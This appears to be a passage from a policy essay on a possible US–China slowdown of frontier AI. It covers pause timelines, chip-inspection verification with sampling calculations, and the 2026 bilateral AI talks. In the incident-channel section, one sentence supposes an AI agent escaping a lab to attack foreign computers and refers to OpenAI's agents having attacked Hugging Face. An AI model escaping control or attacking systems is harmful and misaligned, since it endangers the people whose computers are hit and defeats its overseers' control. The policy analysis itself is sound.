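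None of these policies calls for slower progress. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. Xi and Trump both rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Xi's statements about human control may well be sincere, but a government can want control over AI and still want to develop it first.

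### Would an American pause hand China the lead?

Nolan describes a long-held belief that an American pause would give China the advantage. This is true of a long enough pause, because Chinese developers would keep improving, and chip controls can only affect how long they would need to take the lead.

A rough limit on the delay follows from Ho and colleagues' figures, in which frontier capability rises by 0.55 a year and better methods account for 0.297 of that. Suppose export controls worked so well that Chinese labs could add no computing power at all, but their methods kept improving at the usual rate. Catching up would then take longer by a factor of

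0.55 ÷ 0.297 ≈ 1.85

An American lab could pause for about five and a half months before Chinese labs caught up if they were three months behind, and for about 15 months if they were eight months behind. Real controls are leakier than these estimates assume, which would shorten the time, but Chinese labs would also have fewer new American methods to copy, and a shortage of chips would slow their experiments. American labs probably have a margin of several months, which might be enough for a pause as short as the biologists' at Asilomar but not for one that lasts years.

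Commentators call it "burning the lead" when a developer uses its lead over competitors to spend time on safety. Mowshowitz does not expect American developers to use their full lead this way very often. They can also use a lead only once, so a lab that uses up a five-month lead to fix a problem in one model has none left if the next model has a worse problem.

Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that organizations in China were stealing the most advanced American AI on an industrial scale. If he is right, faster American progress also speeds up China's, a drawback of racing that supporters of the China argument tend to leave out. Better security would help whether or not the labs paused, and it would make any American lead last longer.

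American officials have already accepted some delay for their own reasons. During the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and the government made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6, Nolan reports. These actions delayed sales of finished models, and the labs could continue their research. But they suggest that officials do not believe every week of delay gives China an advantage.

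### Two governments instead of many labs

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, signed the employees' letter in July and thinks a slowdown could start without a worldwide agreement. "The U.S. and China seem like all you'd need to begin with," Ball wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Other countries could join under their influence.

Two parties are easier to organize than eight, and in the model of repeated competition they need much less patience to keep cooperating. Unlike a company, each government could also order its country's developers to stop, which would remove the antitrust problem and the fear that a domestic rival will keep going.

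But the Biological Weapons Convention also depended mainly on two governments, and one of them cheated for nearly two decades. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, most of the danger comes from adding a second team, and the danger grows the more the teams dislike losing to each other. The American and Chinese governments probably mind losing to each other much more than OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they may cooperate less well than a larger group of competing labs would.

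An understanding between two leaders can also end when one of them leaves office. In November Trump told Xi that while the two of them ran their countries, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a slowdown lasting years would need his successor's support.

### Why Chinese leaders might want limits

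The Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to worry about uncontrollable AI. It restricts what chatbots may tell the public, and a system its developers could not restrain would threaten the party's authority as well as its safety. China is also vulnerable to cyberattacks by criminals using AI, including models that Chinese companies released for free. Its leaders could see a benefit in avoiding these dangers without trusting the United States or sharing its values.

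Being behind may give Chinese leaders another motive to accept a joint slowdown. It would hold back the American labs, which have more chips and better models. If Chinese leaders believe that AI will soon speed up its own development, they should prefer a slower race to one they expect to lose.

A freeze at today's levels would preserve the American lead, so Chinese leaders could see it as a trap. They would probably ask for something in return, most obviously chips. Chips would be the most attractive offer Washington could make, but also the most dangerous, because they would make it easier for China to overtake the United States if the agreement collapsed.

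Political control does not guarantee restraint either. The Soviet state used its firm control over scientists to run a secret, illegal program. A government like China's could probably enforce a pause on its companies more thoroughly than the American government could, but it could also order a secret project and keep its staff quiet. Its promises would therefore need more checking than most governments' promises.

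### What inspectors would have to verify

Some experts favor a deal similar to nuclear arms control, with limits on both sides and ways to check them, Nolan reports. For AI, inspectors would have to establish at least three things:

- where each country's advanced chips are, including chips that it made itself, imported illegally or rented abroad;
- whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run;
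- how much computing power goes into research that improves capabilities, since smaller experiments can advance the frontier too.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on, in a form that its owner could not later fake. The developer would keep a log of each training run. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, compare their records with the logs, and repeat parts of the calculation to confirm the logs were accurate.

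Random checks can be surprisingly effective. If inspectors choose chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one from a secret run is

1 − (1 − share of chips in the run)^(number of chips inspected)

For a fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, a 99 percent chance of catching the run requires:

| Chips in the secret run | Share of the fleet | Chips to inspect |
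|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 1.8% | 250 |
| 5,300 | 0.3% | 1,500 |
| 150 | 0.009% | 53,000 |

The first row shows a run of 10^26 operations over 90 days. The second and third show how few chips might produce an equally capable model after one and three years of improvements in algorithms. Inspections would be easy at first but soon become very hard, so inspectors would need the third kind of check, on research itself, as soon as possible.

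These calculations also assume that inspectors have a full list of chips. China would have to declare several hundred thousand smuggled chips, and so admit to something it has good reason to hide. The United States would need production records from SMIC and Huawei. Inspectors could easily find large data centers, but a few thousand chips could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

Both countries would also have to accept equipment that monitors them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained tracking features or "back doors". A verified agreement would require similar features, perhaps in a design that engineers from both countries had examined. American labs would fear that Chinese inspectors might steal their models, so inspectors would need a way to confirm what a chip had been used for without seeing the model's weights. Nobody has yet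 built such a system for use between governments.

### The talks of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, the first trip to China by an American president in nine years. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published a hopeful assessment that the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists from the United States and elsewhere were less sure what the new channels would produce.

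American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they made AI part of their trade negotiations for the first time, during the eighth round, according to the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi came to Washington, where the two governments established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from getting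 worse.

On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account of American aims. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention limits on development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

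A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the new American chip rule, and expected to meet again in Miami in December. The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November, but neither government appears to have announced that it took place.

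The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese lab and attacked American computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick warning might stop officials from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but took nine more years to sign their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles. AI is advancing far too quickly for an agreement to limit it to take that long.

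### Developers in other countries

For now, no third country could easily upset an agreement between the United States and China. All eight developers at or near the frontier are in one of those two countries. France's Mistral and Saudi Arabia's Aramco have trained large models, but neither is close to the leaders, and both depend on chips that the American government could stop them from buying.

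Other countries matter more as sites for data centers. The five singled out in the November rule could host them for companies trying to avoid limits at home, and a pause might tempt American labs to move work there too. An agreement would have to cover the companies' work in every country.

The United States and China could begin a pause by themselves, but within a few years they would need the cooperation of every country with a good computer science department and a few hundred chips. A lab in Seoul or Abu Dhabi that is two years behind today could catch up while the leading labs were paused, and better algorithms would reduce the number of chips it needed each year.
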